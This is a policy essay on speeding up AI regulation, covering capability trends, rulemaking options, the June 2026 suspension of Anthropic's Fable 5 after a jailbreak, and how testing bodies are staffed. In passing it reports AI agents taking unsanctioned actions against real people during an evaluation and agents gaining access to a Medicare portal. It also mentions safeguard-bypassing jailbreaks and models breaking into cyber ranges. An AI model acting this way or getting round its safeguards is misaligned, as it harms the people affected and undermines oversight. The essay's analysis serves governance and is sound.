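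The European figure also overstates the problem because legislators can revise a bill before it passes. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The final text was therefore much less out of date than 500-fold growth suggests. But one of those additions, the threshold of 10^25 operations, was already a poor guide to capability by the time the Commission could enforce it.

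### Whether a predictable improvement is still a jump

Progress looks steadier on another measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Epoch says the best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. The increase from GPT-5 in August 2025 (150 points) to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (167 points) is about 16 points a year. On this measure, the progress that caused alarm in 2026 was close to the usual rate.

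The two measures are compatible, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals can look like a straight line on a different scale. Neither scale is the correct one for a regulator, because neither a point on the index nor an hour of task length corresponds to a fixed amount of harm.

Whether a change counts as a capability jump here depends on how long the regulator needs to respond. A change that a trend line predicted can still be one if the legislature is unable to respond in time. At 14 to 16 points a year, the index would rise by 21 to 24 points during Illinois's 18 months, which is close to the difference of about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

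When progress is predictable, drafters who know that a law will not take effect for 18 months can write it for the models they expect by then rather than the ones they have now. They should leave some margin, because trends can change. Epoch found that its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a regulator who had extended the earlier trend would now be more than a year behind. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

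The index also cannot predict when a particular dangerous skill will appear. An average over many tests can rise smoothly while a model goes from failing at almost every step of a cyberattack to completing all of them. Regulators need forecasts for the few skills they worry about most, but those forecasts are harder to make because they are based on fewer tests.

### Five ways to change a rule

Governments can change rules for AI in at least five ways. The ratings of expertise below are judgements, as before.

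| Method | Speed | Expertise needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Often years | Advisers who can question companies on the legislature's behalf | The bill stalls, or it fits only the latest scandal |
| Delegated rulemaking | About six months under the FRONTIER Act, and sometimes weeks | High, inside the agency | The agency misses its deadline or exceeds its powers |
| Code of practice | Months | High, and much of it comes from industry | The code describes what companies already do |
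| Expiry date | Fixed in advance | Little to set the date, but a lot to review the law | The law lapses by accident, or legislators renew it without reading it |
| Emergency order | Hours or days | High, and needed at once | Officials act on weak evidence |

**New statutes** carry the most authority and are the hardest to enact. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte, who wants these laws and has a degree in AI, called it "a frustratingly slow process".

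The two representatives' FRONTIER Act needed updating before Congress had voted on it. Trahan's new version adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but a Republican president makes the timing uncertain.

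Legislatures sometimes move quickly, usually after a scandal, but they risk writing the law around that scandal. Ramzanali and Lenhart give the example of the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which Congress passed after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's video rental history. The act is limited to video privacy. The current Congress may be doing something similar. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the sponsors of a Stop Rogue AI Act cited the attack on Hugging Face. Their bill would ask a federal standards institute for ways to discover and control AI agents, which is broader than the incident but would do little about other risks such as biological weapons.

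Statutes are slow to change even when legislators only want to move a date. With technical standards running late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties were due to start, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For eight months, companies did not know whether to spend money on complying, and waiting turned out to be cheaper.

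The EU could have avoided this by making the duties start a set period after the standards were ready. But then the standards bodies, where industry has a strong presence, could have postponed the law by working slowly. A fixed date at least forces elected politicians to take responsibility for a delay.

**Delegated rulemaking** lets an agency fill in or change details without a new statute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists three rules that the Commerce Department would have to write within 180 days under the FRONTIER Act. They cover the minimum content of a safety framework, the licensing of the private bodies that assess the largest developers, and the changes to a model or framework that count as significant. The department would publish each draft, take public comments, and issue the final rule.

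The public would wait longer than 180 days for results. The private assessors cannot apply for licences until the licensing rule exists, and King writes that they would then report every six months. Even if licensing took no time and the first report came six months after the rule, a year would have passed. By then the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 3.3 at the slower rate and eight at the faster one.

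King still thinks this design will last, because Congress can replace the parts that depend on the size of today's models without rebuilding the rest. He would also let the department choose and update a set of tests, and the law would cover any model that scores high enough on them. That would fix some of the problems with counting compute, but officials would need to recognize when a test has become too easy, which takes more expertise than raising a compute threshold.

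Agencies can move faster when they already have the authority and the staff. On 16 November the Commerce Department, which has controlled exports for decades, issued an interim rule to deal with a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. An interim rule can take effect before the agency has considered the public's comments. But the new AI office proposed in the FRONTIER Act would have to hire its staff while writing its first three rules.

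**Codes of practice** put the technical detail in a document that experts can update when testing methods change, without a change to the law. Independent experts took about ten months to write the EU's code for general-purpose models, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The weakness of such codes is that developers, who have the most knowledge to contribute, also gain the most from undemanding wording.

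**Expiry dates** force legislators to revisit a law. One part of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on how developers build AI models, but it would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress did nothing, the states would get their powers back, so AI companies would have to persuade Congress to renew the override. If a safety duty expired in the same way, companies could wait for it to lapse.

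Congress may well do nothing and let an AI law lapse, as it did with a major surveillance law. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications, lapsed on 12 June after repeated deadlocks. The agencies will probably continue under existing certifications until March 2027. A safer version would keep the old rules in force while requiring a published review by a set date.

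### The suspension of June 2026

**Emergency orders** are the fastest method. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic on the day Section 702 lapsed. This case shows how such an order can work when no statute was written for it.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called *classifiers* that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards.

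Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a different account, in which Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The next day, Herrera and Nolan write, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to withdraw them.

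The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without government approval, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Both models were offline by 10 p.m., about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the real decision as a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, appears to have had less influence than some of them. CAISI, the department's own testing centre, had apparently tested the model days earlier,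 and its head was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, but the centre's findings seem to have made little difference to the outcome.

The technical question was whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything that other models did not already provide. A tester can check this fairly quickly by giving other models the same task. Anthropic did so and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

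Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed the research and agreed with the company. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders can't check this against CAISI's own assessments because in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing them, according to Transformer.

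The government also has a reasonable case. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for controls before Fable came out. TechSpot also reports that, according to Senator Mark Warner, the agency's director told him Mythos had broken into almost all of its classified systems within hours during an authorised test. No government agency has confirmed this. If it is true, officials had good reason to worry about a public version of the same model whose safety depended on safeguards, and they may not have wanted to wait for a careful study of one jailbreak.

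Even so, Warner's account concerns the model's full abilities, while the order depended on whether the jailbreak had released them. The government had people who could examine that question. The order gave Anthropic no specific details of the concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the company could not easily respond to it.

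A jump in capabilities had not caught the government unprepared either. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and the president had signed an order on testing such models ten days before the suspension. The new problem in June was a weakness that someone found in a safeguard. A forecast of capabilities would not have predicted that, and faster lawmaking would have helped only if lawmakers had already specified how serious a weakness must be before the state steps in.

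Without such a standard, the White House and Anthropic had to negotiate one. Officials first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get round Anthropic's safeguards, but security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible. On 26 June, when the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy officials. The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, and CyberScoop expects this to make Fable harder to use for defending computer systems.

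Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments, which include giving the government early access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that the threat of another shutdown could disrupt the sale. This gives the government influence well beyond its legal powers. It may also explain why it is still unclear whether those powers extended this far. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not write export controls for models that people use over the internet.

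Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on at least the first. A scale like this would make the next emergency decision quicker and easier to defend. But it would also give the companies that wrote it influence over when the government can shut down their products, so officials need enough expertise to change it.

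### Emergency powers with limits

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an AI-specific emergency power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary finding and last up to 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before that order, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

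Each order would have to state its reasons and what the company must do to end it. The company could ask for a fast hearing, in which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

In June these rules would have given Anthropic the information it lacked. The suspension lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it. It is doubtful that the Secretary could have justified the order, because the bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is not otherwise publicly available, and Anthropic could have presented its results from weaker models at the hearing. The government would have needed CAISI, or a similar body, to show that those results were wrong. Officials would know that they might have to defend an order with evidence within weeks, which is probably the bill's best protection against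 orders that ignore expert findings.

The bill also makes this power the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration might avoid the limits by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals. Whether that worked would depend largely on how courts read the word "grounds".

A rival draft would require the government to get a court order before it could block a model. A dangerous model could then stay in use while a judge considered the case, whereas the FRONTIER Act could wrongly deprive a company of its main product for weeks before anyone independent had looked at the evidence. Judges can act within a day in urgent cases, but only if the government presents evidence that a non-specialist can follow, and some of that evidence may be classified.

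The case for acting first is stronger when customers use a model over the internet, because the company can restore access within hours if the order was a mistake. But 45 days is a long time to wait for an independent view. A provisional order that expired after a week or two unless a judge confirmed it would let the government act quickly and still provide an early check. It would also push the government to prepare its technical evidence early.

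Suspending one model doesn't stop other companies from improving theirs. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, and at the faster rate the time horizon of the leading models would roughly double in that period. By the end of the suspension, a rival might be selling a model with the same ability. The government should therefore use the time to prepare, for example by helping hospitals and banks fix the software flaws the model can find.

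Orders also work better if companies can follow them precisely. Anthropic cut off its American customers, even though the order did not cover them, because it had no way to separate them from its other customers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down. If a developer could also disable a single function or cut off a single group of users, officials could ask for something milder.

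### How soon the government finds out

A government can use an emergency power only once it knows there is an emergency. In the Anthropic case, the government learned of the jailbreak within days of the release, partly by luck. Amazon happened to be testing the model, and by one account its chief executive already had a call with the White House scheduled.

Another incident took much longer to reach the authorities. On 18 June, while Fable was still offline, AI agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The government did not learn of this until 10 September, 84 days later. A 45-day emergency order issued on 18 June would have expired almost six weeks before officials knew about the access.

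A reporting duty with a short deadline might have shortened those 84 days if it had covered the event, but faster rulemaking or a larger staff would not have. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor who finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But access to a government portal might fall far short of that definition, so it would matter more whether the bill's separate duty to report critical incidents applied.

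Drafters must also decide when the deadline starts. If it runs from when the developer discovers an incident, a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time than one that monitors them closely. The reporting rule should therefore also require companies to keep records of what their agents do and check those records regularly. An inspector can confirm that a company does both without knowing how to build an agent.

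## Staffing and funding a public body that can test frontier models

Unlike checking a company's records, testing a frontier model takes specialists, whom a government has to find, pay and keep. The main public bodies that could do this testing in Britain, the United States and the EU differ widely in funding, staff and legal power.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | Less than a third of UK AISI's | 145, of whom 38 work on AI safety |
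| Yearly budget | £66 million, before an extra £120 million promised in October | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Computing power | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion | No public figure | No public figure |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, fine companies and restrict sales |
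| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand access, but lawyers dispute whether the law covers models still in testing |

### What the budgets and head counts include

Reports of CAISSI's budget differ mostly because one of them includes part of a loan. In July, Transformer put the budget at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund because the loan is spread over two years. It put the budget of CAISSI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, at almost six times as large. In November, AP put CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The AI Security Institute gives its own budget as £66 million, or about $88 million at July's exchange rate, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million.

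The higher figure is a better guide to what CAISI can spend this year, and the lower one to whether it can offer permanent jobs. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the lower figure was the same in each of the two previous years.

Mint's *AI oversight* notes that UK AISI got £240 million from the government in 2025. That is more than three and a half times its annual budget of £66 million, so it probably covers several years, and adding it to the annual budget would count the same money twice. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises another £120 million but gives no period. Spread over three years, it would raise the budget to about £106 million a year.

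Reports differ slightly on the size of the Brussels team that examines the most capable models. Stan's figure is 36. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports 38, from a Commission official, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure of about 40.

The disagreement about new staff matters more. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was expanding by 38 people. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed those 38 posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Her account is more specific, so the Office probably began enforcing the law without the extra people.

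### Legal powers without enough staff

The AI Office has investigatory powers that neither testing institute has. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

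The Office used the first of these powers in late August. It sent questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release to companies including some of the most advanced developers. It sent another set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

Someone then has to judge the answers. If the 38 people on the safety team were split evenly among five frontier developers, each developer would get seven or eight. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right for catastrophic risks, though it leaves little time for the other providers. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says that more than 150 people are needed and that recruitment is slow, largely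 because the EU's rigid pay levels compete badly with private salaries.

British regulators have also complained more about resources than about powers. On 4 February 2026, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing law already covers most AI-related discrimination, but that limited capacity makes much of their enforcement reactive (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, 2026). The equality commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said was equivalent to a 35% cut.

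Public bodies have an interest in asking for money, and this evidence concerns discrimination and other human-rights harms, not frontier models' ability to help build weapons. None of the three regulators can refuse approval for a new AI product. A British regulator would therefore need a new power, as well as more staff, to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### CAISSI's loss of influence in 2026

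CAISI had skilled staff but could not require anyone to follow their advice. Transformer describes it as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a highly respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Chris Fall, who had served in the Department of Energy during President Trump's first term, replaced him. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why.

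In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and the government suspended Anthropic's models with little regard for the centre's findings. Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety and a former leader of alignment research at OpenAI, left at about the same time.

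The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's resignation. It made Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who already ran the centre's parent office, the centre's acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). In August, members of Congress began to ask why the centre's reports had stopped.

On 12 October, CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In November, AP wrote that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, and that Raman was still only acting director.

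The case for moving the experts is reasonable. A White House official told The Information that the move was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and the decisions in June depended on people close to the president. Specialists working near those people might have had a better chance to explain their findings. But an informal arrangement does not require anyone to listen to them, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials followed their advice or suppressed it.

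More expertise alone would not have solved the problem in June. The centre's staff were well qualified to assess the jailbreak, but they had no authority to make officials wait for their assessment and could not publish it. Their director had also been in the job for about two months.

Congress could remove some of these obstacles. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee approved unanimously, would write the centre's role into law and authorise $20 million a year. It also calls for a study of moving the centre out of its parent institute. Some lawmakers have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department, because a department that exists to promote economic growth may not welcome a finding that slows a product. One alternative is the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and national security experience.

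A permanent legal basis would make the centre harder to close and might make it easier to recruit. To stop a president from dismissing the director or withholding a report, the law would also need to give the director a fixed term, limit the grounds for dismissal and require the centre to publish its findings, except for dangerous details.

### Why UK AISI has more influence

UK AISI also cannot give developers orders, yet Transformer reports that it has more influence than its American counterpart, CAISI. OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. These documents are imperfect evidence of influence, because companies decide what to include and CAISI may have reported problems confidentially. They do show that UK AISI can find faults that developers consider worth acknowledging in public.

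The institute's position inside government helps too. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and supplies evidence to regulators. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. In July the government moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*.

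Testers in both countries have therefore moved closer to the head of government. Britain made the move publicly and officially, and its institute still publishes research. CAISSI's new reporting line is informal, and it has stopped publishing reports. A tester can work close to political power and stay independent if the public can still see its findings.

The British institute was also disrupted when Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department it belonged to on his first day in office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* (2026) reports a warning from the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The article also cites an Institute for Government estimate that a new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity.

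Access is a more serious weakness, because companies give it voluntarily and can withdraw it. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. UK AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

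By October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models that the government did not name. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was confident that access would continue but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain could make access a legal condition of selling a model there, but a developer might then release the model elsewhere first.

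### Competing with the laboratories for staff

A testing body recruits from the same small group of people as the companies it tests. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

In 2016, when OpenAI was still a small non-profit, it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, about $1.9 million and another researcher, Ian Goodfellow, more than $800,000, according to its tax return. The ceiling on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most American civil servants in professional jobs, was about $160,000, so Sutskever earned about twelve times the federal maximum and Goodfellow about five times. They were among the best-known researchers in the field, and most of their colleagues would have earned less. But by 2025 the federal ceiling had risen only to $195,200, while AI companies had become far richer.

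In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a law that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) argues that a well-funded American testing centre would find staff harder to afford than computing power. Testing mostly means running a finished model, which is fairly cheap compared with training one. The centre would also have to pay for secure facilities for classified work.

UK AISI has attracted more than 100 technical staff, including people from leading laboratories, so pay cannot be the only thing that matters to them. The institute offers large computers, early access to models and a chance to influence what governments do. CAISI can offer less of this after a year in which it lost two directors and stopped publishing. A researcher might accept a lower salary to do important work, but not if officials are likely to ignore the results.

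### Ways to get more expertise

Higher pay is the most direct way for an agency to compete for technical experts. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a plan to let CAISSI pay critical technical experts more than the General Schedule allows. The same draft would have let the Labor Department appoint up to 20 AI experts, but only at the schedule's top grade, so the department would still have had trouble competing for them.

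OpenAI suggests hiring powers like those the government used for CHIPS for America, its programme to support semiconductor manufacturing. Khan points out that these powers speed up hiring but do not close the pay gap. Even a generous pay scale will not match the largest offers, so an agency has to look for people who care about more than pay.

Secondments bring in specialists for a limited time while their employer keeps a job open for them. Kratsios favours a similar idea, bringing experts into government for "tours of duty". A specialist on a one-year tour who spends three months getting a security clearance and learning the job has nine months left to do it. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, finds that these exchanges can build expertise inside a regulator but may leave it more dependent on outsiders if the knowledge leaves with the person. The regulator can limit that loss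 by pairing visitors with permanent staff and having them document their methods. It also has to keep visitors out of decisions about their own employers.

A fellowship can cost the government less because a foundation or university may pay the salary. But the Great American AI Act would have required the fellow and the head of the agency to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions". A fellow could help run a test, but a permanent official would have to decide what the government should do about the result. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means an agency could not fill its senior posts with fellows.

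Charging the industry would give an agency income that depends less on Congress. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, and they pay for a significant share of its reviews. Von Knebel writes that approvals became faster but that more drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons. His brief gives no figures, and faster reviews could lead to more withdrawals no matter who paid for them. The risk to safety is greatest when companies negotiate review deadlines in return for their fees, as drug companies do with the FDA.

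AI companies could easily afford such fees. If five developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year. That would be 0.6% of the roughly $3.3 billion a year that a company barely qualifying for the top tier of the FRONTIER Act would spend on AI development. But the agency would get a fifth of its income from each company, so it might be reluctant to lose one. Congress could reduce the companies' influence by basing the fee on company size, collecting it like a tax, and promising nothing in return about speed or results.

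Shared laboratories would spare each agency from building its own. The Great American AI Act would have set up a testing programme for national laboratories, other public bodies and companies, including work on automated tests and security weaknesses. But users would have had to reimburse the national laboratories unless the Commerce Secretary waived the charge. Without that waiver, a centre with $10 million a year could not have used the laboratories much.

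The draft would also have made the National AI Research Resource permanent, giving researchers, public bodies and small companies computing power and data. Public computers are useful for developing tests and examining open-weight models, which testers can run themselves. They are less useful for closed models, which usually run on machines the developer controls. UK AISI benefits from its computing power partly because it also has the staff to use it and agreements that give it access to closed models.

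### Whether the FRONTIER Act's new office could do its job

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of these problems for others to solve. It gives nearly all of its administrative work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The bill creates this post in its definitions and does not mention CAISSI. It authorises no money for the office, grants no special pay or hiring powers, and allows only limited fees.

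The earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given similar duties to CAISSI and authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, along with fees from large developers and the private bodies that assess them. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money, so CAISSI would still have needed a separate spending law. Congress could also fund the new office through a spending law, but the July bill gives no figure for what the work should cost.

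The office has 180 days after the bill becomes law to issue three rules. If the Secretary appoints someone after 30 days and the first specialists start work 90 days later, 60 days remain. A 30-day public comment period would leave the specialists another 30 days to draft all three rules, read the comments and produce final versions. The office would probably miss the deadline or use drafts from outside, and developers have the most material to offer.

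Money determines how many specialists it could have. If each one costs $400,000 a year, including benefits, equipment and office space, then:

| Yearly budget | Specialists it could pay for |
|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISSI's regular funding) | 25 |
| $20 million (AI Security and Innovation Act) | 50 |
| $100 million (Great American AI Act) | 250 |

These are upper limits, because an agency also needs lawyers and managers. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored all three bills, said in July that CAISSI would eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer adds that a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the committee that controls spending.

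The FRONTIER Act's office would also have to license private assessors, review incident reports and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. It would have to recruit for this work while CAISSI, in the same department, was recruiting the same kind of people. The bill's sponsors could still restore the missing provisions as they rewrite it.

They could also have the office start with the register and the list of reportable incidents, which need fewer specialists, and write the rules for private assessors once it has the staff. State laws should stay in force in the meantime. Khan warns that if Congress overrides them before the federal system works, developers could operate for years under neither state nor federal rules.

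### Tests that have to finish on time

OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISSI evaluation before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre lacked the staff or equipment to finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

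Khan concludes that this requirement binds developers only as far as the centre has the capacity to test. The number of evaluations it can finish before the deadline is roughly:

evaluations = staff × days available ÷ person-days per evaluation

Suppose the centre has 25 testers and 30 working days, and each evaluation takes 150 person-days. It can finish five evaluations. If developers submit eight models in that period, three could be released untested. The next generation of models may be able to work on longer tasks and need twice as much testing. The same staff could then finish only two evaluations and part of a third, so the law would cover fewer models even though nobody had changed it.

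The waiver also gives developers a reason to submit models when the centre is busy, and it lets an administration that dislikes the requirement weaken it by cutting the centre's budget. OpenAI would delay the requirement until the centre had enough expertise and capacity, which helps at the start but not if staff leave later.

Khan suggests replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The centre would have, say, another 30 days to finish, so the government's staff shortage could delay the developer's release. That is unfair to a careful company, but it gives every company a reason to support proper staffing at the centre. The extension would need a firm limit, since otherwise a weak or hostile agency could hold back a model by never completing its work.

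Congress could also fund testing by charging a fee for each evaluation, so that the centre's income would grow with the number of models it had to examine. The fee would have to cover the cost of employing testers hired in advance, because a specialist recruited after a model arrives will probably start too late to test it.

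## Testing what models can do, and knowing when the tests fail

Even a testing centre with enough staff and money has to produce findings that officials can act on. Evaluating a model takes seven steps, each of which requires particular skills and depends on something the developer controls.

| Step | Expertise needed | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Specialists in the danger, with officials setting priorities | What it reveals about risks it has already noticed |
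| Build the tasks | Contributory, in testing and in the field at risk | Whether test questions end up in its training data |
| Get access | Engineers and lawyers | Which version testers see, and with which safeguards |
| Run the model | Contributory, in getting the best out of a model | Knowledge of the settings that suit the model |
| Score the runs | Engineers who can spot cheating | Whether testers can read the model's reasoning |
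| Interpret the scores | Interactional, plus statistics | Its own test results, and sometimes what testers may publish |
| Decide what to do | General knowledge, with expert advice | Everything, if the arrangement is voluntary |

### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The range tests whether a model could get into a well-secured company without human help. Earlier ranges contained weaknesses for the model to find, but this one had no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences. The work took five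 months, and much of it required experts in network security rather than AI.

The institute also needed OpenAI to agree to provide versions of its models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI similarly supplied the finished model, a version without the usual guardrails and access to the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). In return, OpenAI could review METR's post and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

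METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a testing process that usually takes at least one or two weeks. Testers first use a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools. They then run each task in a larger set six times. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, some tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs by hand.

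Testers also have to prevent a dangerous model from acting outside the test. During a routine evaluation this year, AI agents at the AI Security Institute took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access. Testers therefore need their own security engineers, even if the developer has already tested the model.

Computing power is another possible obstacle. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) that only people who can afford it will be able to hold the laboratories to account. Zero Energy was cheap to run. The median cost was $168 per attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra, or about $2,000 for twelve attempts, and the specialists' five months probably cost far more. But Frazier's concern is reasonable for larger tests, because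 AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A centre that limits computing power to save money may therefore conclude that a model is safer than it is.

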